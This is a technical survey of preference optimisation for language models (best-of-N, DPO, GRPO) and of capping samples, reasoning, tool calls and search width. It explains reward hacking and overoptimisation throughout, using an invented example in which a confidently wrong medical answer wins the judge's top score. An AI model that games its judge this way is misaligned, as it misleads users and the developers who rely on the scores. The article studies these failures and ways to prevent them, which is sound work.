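# Limiting the generator in preference optimisation: caps on samples, reasoning length, tool calls and search width

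## The generator, the judge and the four limits

Preference optimisation is a family of methods that improve a language model by comparing its outputs. A generator, the model that developers want to improve, produces several outputs for the same prompt. A judge scores or ranks them, and the winners either go to a user or are used to train the generator. The approach suits language because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

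Generating more gives the system a better chance of finding an excellent output, but because judges make mistakes, it also raises the chance of finding a poor one that the judge overrates. Developers can restrict the generator by capping the number of outputs it samples, the length of its reasoning, the number of calls it makes to outside tools, and the number of partial solutions it explores.

### One round on one prompt

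A round begins with a prompt, x. The generator assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, and the system draws N complete outputs, called candidates, from that distribution. The judge then gives each candidate a score, r(x, y).

The judge is often a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Developers fit it to human comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a scores two points higher than b, the probability that the person prefers a is 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score means little unless it is compared with another from the same judge. In other systems the judge is a second language model prompted for a verdict, or a program that checks a final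 answer or runs tests on code.

Methods differ in how they use the judge's scores. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest. It does not change the generator's weights.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the candidates into training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to one prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Human annotators can choose between the two, or an automatic judge can. The method derives from an older objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the generator's distance from a reference model π₀, normally the generator as it was before this stage of training. That objective has an exact solution:

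π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is expensive, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

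Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. Standard DPO samples no answers during fine-tuning, so a cap on candidates takes effect earlier, when developers assemble the pairs.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses the scores themselves. For each prompt, the generator samples a group of G candidates. Each candidate's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four candidates scoring 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.28, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the tokens (word pieces) of the first candidate more probable and those of the last less probable. A clipping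 rule limits the size of each update, and another term penalises distance from a reference model. If all the candidates score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal on that prompt. The updated generator produces the next group, so any error in the judging affects the candidates that the judge scores later.

### Judge score and true quality

The judge score is a proxy for true quality, which may be correctness or a person's considered preference. The score equals true quality plus an error. A judge whose errors are small on average may still be a poor guide to the winning candidate's quality, because picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are inflated by large errors. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where the generator also drifts towards outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

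Suppose a judge favours confident wording. A user asks whether a painkiller is safe to combine with a blood-pressure drug, and the generator can produce three kinds of answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Share of samples | True quality | Bonus for confidence | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with suitable caveats | 50% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Correct but vague | 48% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
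| Wrong, with no trace of doubt | 2% | 1 | 8 | 9 |

A single sample has an average quality of 6.4. Best-of-4 raises that to 7.3, because four samples usually include the careful answer but not the wrong one. With best-of-200, the samples almost always include the wrong answer, and average quality drops to 1.1. The average judge score rises from 7.1 to 8.0 to 9.0 over the same three settings.

This pattern, in which the judge score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and studied it in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Some later definitions are narrower. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the word only when a higher judge score strictly lowers true reward, which excludes a plateau.

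Reward hacking means getting a high judge score through an error or loophole in the judging. The term describes how a candidate wins, whereas overoptimisation describes a trend across amounts of optimisation, and one can occur without the other. In the example, best-of-4 returns the confident falsehood about 8% of the time. Each of those wins is a reward hack, even though four candidates give better results than one on average. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as requiring the optimised system to end up with lower true reward than the system it started from, which would include best-of-200 but not best-of-4.

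Real judges have biases like the one in the example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists an authoritative tone among the surface features that a generator can exploit. In work reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), however, reward models marked down hedged statements but also scored emphatic statements below plain ones, so the bias looks more like a penalty for doubt than a reward for emphasis. Automatic checkers miss other kinds of faults. For example, a program that compares only final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

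A better judge may not make limits unnecessary, because a judge can be good enough for a given amount of optimisation and still be unsafe under more. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies (all the ways a generator might distribute its probabilities), this condition essentially fails unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy alike.

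Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved a generator. It is the sum, over all outputs y, of π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π is the new distribution and π₀ is the old one. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a generator has only two possible answers, one hedged and one assured, and training raises the share of the assured answer from 20% to 80%. The divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83 nats.

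Tracking the divergence is useful because a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, and a generator close to its starting point still produces such outputs. But the divergence does not show whether a change was good. It would still be 0.83 nats if the assured answer had been the correct one. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

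### What each limit restricts

A limit on candidates fixes N in best-of-N or G in GRPO. It controls how many complete outputs the judge chooses from, but not their content.

Reasoning limits apply within a single candidate. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and a reasoning budget is the maximum number of tokens they may use for that working. A limit on total output length also covers the answer.

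Some generators can also use tools, for instance to search the web or run code. A tool-call budget caps the number of calls to each tool within one attempt. This limits resource use, how much outside information can enter a candidate, and how many effects the attempt can have on other systems.

The limit on search applies where a system builds solutions step by step and abandons the weak ones early. The judge is a process reward model, which scores partial solutions, and the system keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a beam width of 4 and four continuations of each one kept, the judge scores 16 partial solutions at every step and the system drops 12. The judge's errors can matter at every pruning step, rather than only at the end as in best-of-N, because a good line of reasoning that the judge underrates early is never finished.

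Any of these limits may be hard or soft. The system enforces a hard cap by stopping generation or refusing a call. A soft cap discourages use beyond a target without preventing it, through an instruction in the prompt or a penalty in training. Suppose a training run subtracts 0.001 points for every reasoning token beyond 2,000. A candidate with 3,000 tokens loses one point, but it still wins if the judge rates it more than a point above its rivals. Soft caps make sense for reasoning and tool calls, where the generator determines when to stop. The number of candidates and the beam width are usually settings in the surrounding program, so limits on them tend to be hard.

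A limit on KL divergence can also be soft or hard. The objective behind DPO uses a soft penalty, weighted by β, while Aouad and colleagues set a budget K that the divergence may not exceed. Best-of-N controls the divergence only implicitly, through the choice of N, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) explains.

A limit has very different effects in training than at inference, when the finished model answers users. At inference, a cap affects only one response. If best-of-200 picks the confident falsehood about the painkiller, one user gets a bad answer and the generator doesn't change. If the same answer scores highest in a GRPO group during training, the update makes its wording more probable, possibly even on prompts unrelated to medicine. A value of N that works well for selection is therefore weak evidence about the right group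 size for training.

Most training limits also apply per prompt, and a run contains many prompts. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an openly released model for mathematics and search, reports one GRPO configuration with 384 problems per step, 8 responses to each problem and at most 65,536 new tokens per response. A single step can therefore produce up to 3,072 responses and about 200 million tokens. These settings don't limit the number of steps, and small gains from exploiting the judge can accumulate from one step to the next. Limiting the whole run requires a separate rule, such as a maximum number of updates or a ceiling on the total KL divergence.

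### Two reasons for a cap

The familiar reason to cap the generator is that candidates, reasoning tokens and tool calls all take money and time, and at some point another one improves the result by less than it costs. A cap also limits how much the search can exploit the judge's errors, which would matter even if computing were free. Wang and colleagues treat this as budgeting optimisation against an imperfect judge. They extend the idea to inference, where some methods tune the search to stop before it reaches the region where exploiting those errors is rewarded.

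A cap can save money without making the judge harder to exploit, or limit exploitation without saving money. Halving the reasoning budget may cut costs considerably, but a judge that favours confident wording remains as easy to exploit, because a confident sentence takes no more tokens than a doubtful one. Conversely, a system could generate 200 candidates and show the judge four of them at random. It would incur the cost of 200 and get the quality of best-of-4, which in the painkiller example is far better than the quality of best-of-200. A KL penalty in training is a more realistic example of the same effect. It holds the generator near its starting point but adds some expense, because the system must also compute the reference model's probabilities.

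Lowering N serves both purposes at once, which makes them easy to confuse. They still call for different values. A cap for the sake of cost depends on prices and on how much the user gains from a better answer, while a cap against exploitation depends on the judge. Aouad and colleagues make the dependence explicit in a simplified model where the true qualities of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If M comparisons are all the information available about quality, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in true quality over the starting generator is at most

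s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once the KL budget K passes the logarithmic term, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling on the gain. Doubling the number of comparisons used to train the judge raises the useful budget by at most about 0.7 nats, so even a much larger training set allows only a little more optimisation. The bound does not by itself predict that quality will fall once K passes the logarithmic term. It also doesn't depend on the price of computing, so cheaper hardware would not change it.

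## How the number of candidates affects the chosen answer

Best-of-N has a single setting, the number of candidates N. Raising N shifts the returned answers away from the generator's ordinary output and selects answers from higher in the range of judge scores. The shift away from ordinary output grows slowly, which makes a large N look safer than it is.

### What each doubling adds

The KL divergence between the winners and single samples captures the first effect. If no two outputs tie on the judge score, it depends only on N:

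KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the generator is log N − (N − 1)/N. An output's rank u is the share of the generator's outputs that the judge scores lower. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N·u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs. Log u averages −1/N for these outputs, which gives the formula.

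When candidates can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. If the three answers in the painkiller example were the generator's only possible outputs, best-of-200 would have a divergence of about 3.8 nats, compared with the formula's 4.3.

| Candidates (N) | KL divergence (nats) | Average share of outputs scoring above the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 5.9% |
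| 64 | 3.17 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.002% |

Doubling the number of candidates, N, adds at most log 2 (0.69 nats) to the divergence, but it roughly halves the share of outputs that score above the winner. A judge can be badly wrong about the highest-scoring outputs without anyone noticing. Suppose a judge overrates every output in its own top 0.1%. It still looks accurate on a test set of ordinary outputs, since only one in a thousand comes from that region. Best-of-10 returns an answer from that region about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, although the divergence rises only from 1.4 to 5.9 nats.

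### The first careful measurement

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as the number of candidates, N, grows. Using human raters would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they defined true quality by the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. A GPT-3 generator then produced candidates, a proxy chose among them, and the gold model scored the chosen answer.

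Gold scores first rose with N and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single sample followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The researchers chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on a new run up to N = 60,000, so the test was a real prediction.

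On this curve, the gain declines gradually as the number of candidates rises past the best N. If a proxy's best N were 64, best-of-1,000 would still keep about 87% of the peak gain, and the gain would not disappear until roughly 900,000 candidates. A developer could therefore sample several times the best N with little loss of quality, though this would take considerably more computing.

The proxy mattered more than the generator. Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. This is only weak evidence that a cap on N can stay the same when the generator improves, because only two sizes were tested.

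Gao and colleagues also used the same proxies in reinforcement learning, where the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

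*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-N fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall seems more robust than any particular formula for it.

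Random error in the judge does not explain why quality rises and then falls as candidates are added. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher score always predicts higher quality. The expected rise in quality is a fraction of the rise in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. When the noise varies as much as quality does, that fraction is one half, so adding candidates still helps. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must be worse at the top of the score range than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

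An obvious weakness of their setup is that the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, and the experiment measures disagreement between models rather than between a model and people. It also leaves out any gap between what raters mark as better and what they want. The paper also advises caution in extrapolating, because its generators were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete at the top

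For problems with a right answer, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides the candidates into correct and incorrect ones. If the generator is right with probability p, then N samples contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

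Suppose a judge's scores for correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and its scores for incorrect answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies near μ + σ√(2 log m), so the standard deviation matters more as m grows. A judge that rates correct answers higher on average can therefore still pick an incorrect one when the number of candidates N is large, if its scores for incorrect answers vary more (σw > σc), because a few of those scores will be very high.

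With two candidates, the judge's choice affects accuracy only when exactly one is correct. If the judge picks the correct one with probability q, moving from one candidate to two changes accuracy from p to p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is an improvement whenever q exceeds one half. If scores are normally distributed, this means that correct answers have a higher mean score than wrong ones (μc > μw). There are four phases, depending on whether the second candidate raises or lowers accuracy and whether correct or wrong answers eventually win as more candidates are added.

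| First step | Limit for very large N | Course of accuracy | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 100% | Steady rise | μc > μw, σc > σw |
| Down | 100% | Dip, then recovery | μc < μw, σc > σw |
| Up | 0% | Rise, then fall | μc > μw, σw > σc |
| Down | 0% | Steady fall | μc < μw, σw > σc |

If the standard deviations are equal, the distribution with the higher mean wins as the number of candidates goes to infinity. Yano and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the rise followed by a fall that Gao and colleagues call "overoptimisation".

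In that phase it is natural to ask when the incorrect answers catch up. Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives √(2 log n) = (μc − μw)/(σw − σc), and therefore

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

This holds only for normal scores with μc above μw and σw above σc. If μc − μw = 1 and σc = 1, n* is about 7 when σw is 1.5 and about 3,000 when σw is 1.25. Halving σw − σc raises n* to the fourth power, so a small error in estimating the spreads can change n* by orders of magnitude.

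The crossover scale n* marks where the two highest scores draw level, not the best N. Accuracy can start to fall long before n*, as soon as incorrect answers become more common among the likely winners. The formula also leaves out p. If half of all candidates are correct, numerical integration puts the peak in the first example at around five candidates, which is close to n*. In the second example, accuracy peaks at about 74% near 30 candidates and falls to about 63% by 3,000. Yano and colleagues report that n* matched the peak well in their simulations, but that agreement depends on the parameters.

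In a test with real judges, six reward models scored an existing collection of 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and generator in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean but incorrect answers had the larger spread, the combination that predicts accuracy will eventually fall as the number of candidates grows.

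The practical harm is smaller than that figure suggests. The theory puts no upper limit on how large N must be before the fall begins, and if the spreads are nearly equal, n* is far larger than any number of candidates a developer would sample. For the four reward models with full published figures, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 candidates. With the smallest model, it rose from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192. The harm was concentrated in a subset of problems, on which the same model's accuracy fell from 16.3% at 256 candidates to 3.7% at 8,192.

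An imperfect judge makes progress slow, even where the chance of choosing a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of samples, N, grows. If the generator is right 10% of the time, the chance that 64 samples contain no correct answer is only 0.1%, and it shrinks exponentially with N. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, the chance of choosing a wrong answer shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of N. Much of the benefit of extra samples therefore depends on how well the judge recognises a correct answer that is already among them.

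### Stopping without knowing which answers are correct

Computing n* requires the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers, but the candidates are unlabelled at inference. Yano and colleagues therefore fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the judge scores for the current prompt. They treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones, then compute n* from the fit. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 candidates, the component with the lower mean has the larger spread, and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of candidates drawn. The system then returns the highest-scoring candidate.

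With a maximum of 8,192 candidates, the rule reduced computation by 21% to 32% across the four reward models. Accuracy over all problems barely changed for three of them and rose by 0.7 percentage points for the fourth. On the problems where overoptimisation occurred, the smallest reward model's accuracy was 7.9% with the rule and 3.7% without it.

That is an improvement, but 7.9% is still only about half of what the same judge achieved with 256 candidates. Because n* can lie far above the peak, a rule that waits for n* can be expected to stop late on some problems. Poor fits to the scores may also contribute. The rule looks like a good way to save money without losing accuracy, but it only partly protects against exploiting the judge. Other rules for stopping or hedging exist, and Yano and colleagues found that theirs performed about as well as or better than five variants of one competitor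 at equal budgets.

The rule also depends on the higher component being the correct one. When incorrect answers have the higher mean and correct ones the larger spread, accuracy dips and then recovers, and the rule may stop during the dip. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduced that to 0.4%, and the rule could still act in 57% of cases where stopping might help. The method has no obvious use for open-ended writing, where candidates don't divide into correct and incorrect.

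### A bound on expected quality

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) provides a more general theory that covers tasks where quality is a matter of degree. It compares the chosen answers with those of a better model, the comparator, and defines regret as the expected true quality of the comparator's answers minus that of the answers from the method under study. Two quantities determine how well best-of-N can do.

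The judge's error, ε, is the root mean squared difference between the judge's score and true quality on the generator's ordinary samples. Coverage, C, measures how readily the generator produces the comparator's answers, and a lower value is better. C is the average, over the comparator's answers, of the comparator's probability divided by the generator's. If the comparator always gives one particular answer and the generator gives it 5% of the time, C is 20.

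Suppose quality lies between 0 and R. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because more samples make it more likely that one is as good as the comparator's. The second term grows with the judge's error and with N. It grows with N because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so the judge's mean squared error can be up to N times as high among chosen outputs as among ordinary samples.

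Take R = 1 and C = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two terms are equal at N = 100 if the judge error is 0.01, and at about N = 460 if it is 0.001. A judge ten times as accurate therefore justifies fewer than five times as many candidates. The best N is higher when the generator has worse coverage, because it needs more candidates to find a good answer, and lower when the judge is less accurate.

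Huang and colleagues also prove that this trade-off makes best-of-N suboptimal even at the ideal N. In the worst case, its regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the limit for any method working from samples and scores is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times ε. They attribute the gap to a conflict in choosing N, because best-of-N needs a large N to find good answers but can avoid the judge's errors only by keeping N small.

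### Separating the search from the caution

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate parameter, β. Each possible answer y gets the probability

π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}

where π₀ is the generator's distribution, r is the judge score and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers scoring below λ are never returned. Above it, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its margin, so a very high score helps but cannot take over completely.

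The algorithm draws N candidates and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of about R/β, however large N gets.

In the painkiller example with unlimited candidates, setting β = 1 gives a threshold of about 6.1, which rules out the vague answer. The new method then gives the careful answer 94% of the time and the confident falsehood 6% of the time, for an average quality of 7.6. Best-of-N would return only the falsehood with unlimited candidates, and its average quality doesn't exceed 7.3 for any N. The new method still needs a sensible value of β, because at 0.02 or below it also returns only the falsehood.

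When β is tuned to the judge's error and the generator's coverage, regret is proportional to √(C · ε²), which matches the theoretical limit. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates, N, grows. Actual quality can still decline if the algorithm starts out better than the guarantee, but it will not fall below the guaranteed level.

In experiments on mathematics and science questions, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-N depended on the reward model. With the small generator Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N with 8,192 candidates did 5.6% worse than a single sample. The pessimistic method did 0.9% better than a single sample, within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-N and 12.4% for the pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues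 tuned β for their own method but held N at 8,192 for best-of-N, so the comparison does not show that the pessimistic method beats best-of-N with a well-chosen cap on candidates.

They suspect right-or-wrong scoring hides the benefit. If the comparator chooses evenly among all the correct answers, a stronger coverage condition holds automatically, and best-of-N with a good choice of N is then near-optimal too. Their theory predicts a larger advantage on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as grading whole proofs, but they did not test this in these experiments.

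### A different verdict under win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question the objective, because reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true quality for an essay or a conversation. They therefore measure success by win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh sample from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win. Similarly, they measure the judge's error as the rate at which it puts two ordinary samples in the wrong order. Rescaling the judge's scores changes neither this error rate nor which candidate wins.

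Sriraman and Block's bound has the same two-part structure. If the judge misorders answers at rate e, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall in win rate against a comparator is at most N · e plus the share of the comparator's probability that exceeds N times the generator's. The generator could not supply that share even with a perfect judge. They also show that, in the worst case, no method limited to samples and scores can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for win rate.

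It still overoptimises when N is too large, because the N · e term keeps growing. Their remedy, which is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, is to choose a number M, draw N candidates, and return one at random from the top N/M by judge score. With M = 4 and N = 200, the system picks at random among the 50 highest-scoring candidates. For a fixed M, the bound on the shortfall contains M · e instead of N · e, and the only part that depends on N is 1/N, which shrinks as N grows.

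In the painkiller example with M = 4 and very many candidates, the top quarter of outputs is 92% careful answers and 8% confident falsehoods, and average quality is about 7.4. The variant stops reward hacking from growing with N, but 8% of users would still get the falsehood, so Sriraman and Block's description of it as eliminating reward hacking is imprecise. It also needs a good value of M, since with M = 50 the top 2% of outputs is all falsehoods. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the standard choice where no guarantee for large N is needed.

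They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than their variant on win rate. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two proofs use different measures of quality. In the cases where best-of-N does badly on expected quality, the judge is badly wrong about a small set of unlikely outputs. These outputs can greatly change the average but hardly affect win rate, because a bad answer counts as one loss however bad it is.

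If the confident falsehood in the painkiller example is dangerous, its true quality might be −100 instead of 1. A single sample then has an average quality of 4.4, while best-of-4 averages −0.5 because it returns the falsehood four times as often. Best-of-4's win rate against a single sample is still 67%. The judge's misordering rate also stays at about 4%, although the judge's squared error is now enormous. The right cap for expected quality is therefore one candidate, even though best-of-4 clearly improves the win rate.

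The dispute matters mainly for open-ended tasks in which some mistakes are much worse than others, because the two objectives agree up to a constant factor when every answer is simply right or wrong. A developer who sets N by win rate for an open-ended task may choose a value that produces answers most users prefer but that seriously harm a few of them.

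## Fixed and adaptive limits on candidates at selection time

In best-of-N theory, the right number of candidates depends on quantities that operators rarely know, such as the judge's error on ordinary outputs. In practice, operators either measure which N works best or use a rule that determines when to stop sampling for each prompt.

### Tuning a fixed number

To tune a fixed N, the operator needs prompts like those the system will face and a trusted measure of quality, such as an answer key, a test suite or careful human ratings. The prompts should not have been used to train the judge. For each prompt, the operator generates M candidates and records the judge score and trusted label of each. The operator then uses these records to calculate the average quality of best-of-N for every N of interest.

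A single pool of M scored candidates is enough to compute the whole best-of-N curve, up to N = M. If the candidates are ranked from lowest to highest judge score and N of them are drawn at random without replacement, the candidate at rank k wins with probability C(k − 1, N − 1)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses this formula to compute exact best-of-N curves from pools of 960 scores. Multiplying each candidate's trusted label by its probability of winning and adding the results gives the average quality of the winner.

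When best-of-N is estimated from a pool of M candidates, the top-ranked candidate is selected with probability N/M. In a pool of 100, its label has a weight of 4% in the estimate for best-of-4 but 50% in the estimate for best-of-50. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest N being estimated.

Quality usually changes slowly near the best N, so a smaller N may be the better choice. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, if the best N is 64, best-of-16 keeps about 94% of the gain with a quarter of the samples. The operator should measure the best N again whenever the judge, the generator or the mix of prompts changes.

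### HedgeTune

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best N by solving an equation. It first converts each judge score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u. The average quality of best-of-N is the integral of q(u) times the winner's density, N·u^(N−1). Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

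∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. Raising N slightly therefore moves probability from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it, and the equation's solution is the N at which this shift stops helping. In the painkiller example, the solution is 3.85, which HedgeTune rounds to 4.

The algorithm needs pairs of judge scores and true scores for a sample of responses, but not the generator's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest that a language model judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, could supply the true scores. The resulting N then depends on how accurate that second model is. If it and the original judge both overrate confident wording, the calibration will set N too high.

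The labels must also cover the kinds of outputs likely to be selected. A random sample of 1,000 responses contains, on average, one from the judge's top 0.1%, but most of the answers chosen by best-of-1,000 come from that range. An operator considering a large N should label extra high-scoring responses and weight them to correct for their overrepresentation in the sample.

HedgeTune also assumes that quality has a single turning point as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, but the claim is too broad. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are wrong, the next 45% are right, the next 4.99% are wrong and the top 0.01% are right. Accuracy is then 45% with one candidate, 75% with four, under 2% with 100 and over 99% with 50,000. The claim holds for best-of-N if true quality rises and then falls only once as the judge's percentile increases. The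 labels already determine the whole curve, so plotting it takes little extra work and shows whether the solution is the best N.

### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its judge score. When λ = 0, the choice is uniformly random, which is equivalent to taking a single sample. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

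The parameter λ limits how far selection can move the output distribution, however many candidates the system draws. If scores are percentiles, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that the KL divergence from the generator is at most

log( N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−λ)) )

which approaches λ as N grows. With λ = 2 and 100 candidates, the divergence is at most 1.9 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100, and no number of candidates can push it above 2. Aminian and colleagues find that this smoothing helps most when the judge is poor.

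In the painkiller example with unlimited candidates and λ = 1, applied to the raw judge scores, soft best-of-N returns the careful answer 81% of the time and the falsehood 9% of the time. Average quality is 7.1, compared with 1.1 for best-of-200 and 7.3 for best-of-4. No other λ does noticeably better. Softer selection can improve answers when a system samples too many candidates, but here a cap of four gives slightly better answers and uses less compute.

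Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a candidate, and returns the highest-scoring one. The operator can therefore set the average number of candidates to any value from one upward, including fractions. Khalaf and colleagues show that the resulting distribution is very close to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective behind DPO. At the same average judge percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact solution.

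That near-optimality applies to the judge score. Best-of-Poisson still returns the candidate with the highest judge score, and true quality can fall as μ grows. In the painkiller example, its best setting averages 4.4 candidates and gives a quality of 7.2, so randomising the number of candidates brings no benefit.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three methods in two ways. First, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the judge score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates. Because the researchers built in the fault that the tuning corrects, the experiment shows only that the tuning works when its assumptions hold.

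The second test was closer to practice. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and small judges with 44 million parameters learned from its preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels corrupted. Each judge scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimisation occurred, tuning any of the three methods avoided the decline. The best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the judge, when a judge consistently disagreed with the true scores. The generator had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the test provides little evidence of how often current systems need such tuning.

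### Stopping when another candidate is not worth its cost

With a fixed N, the system generates as many candidates for a prompt whose first candidate is excellent as for one whose first ten are poor. With a stopping rule, it scores candidates as they arrive and generates another only while the expected gain outweighs the extra compute. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found.

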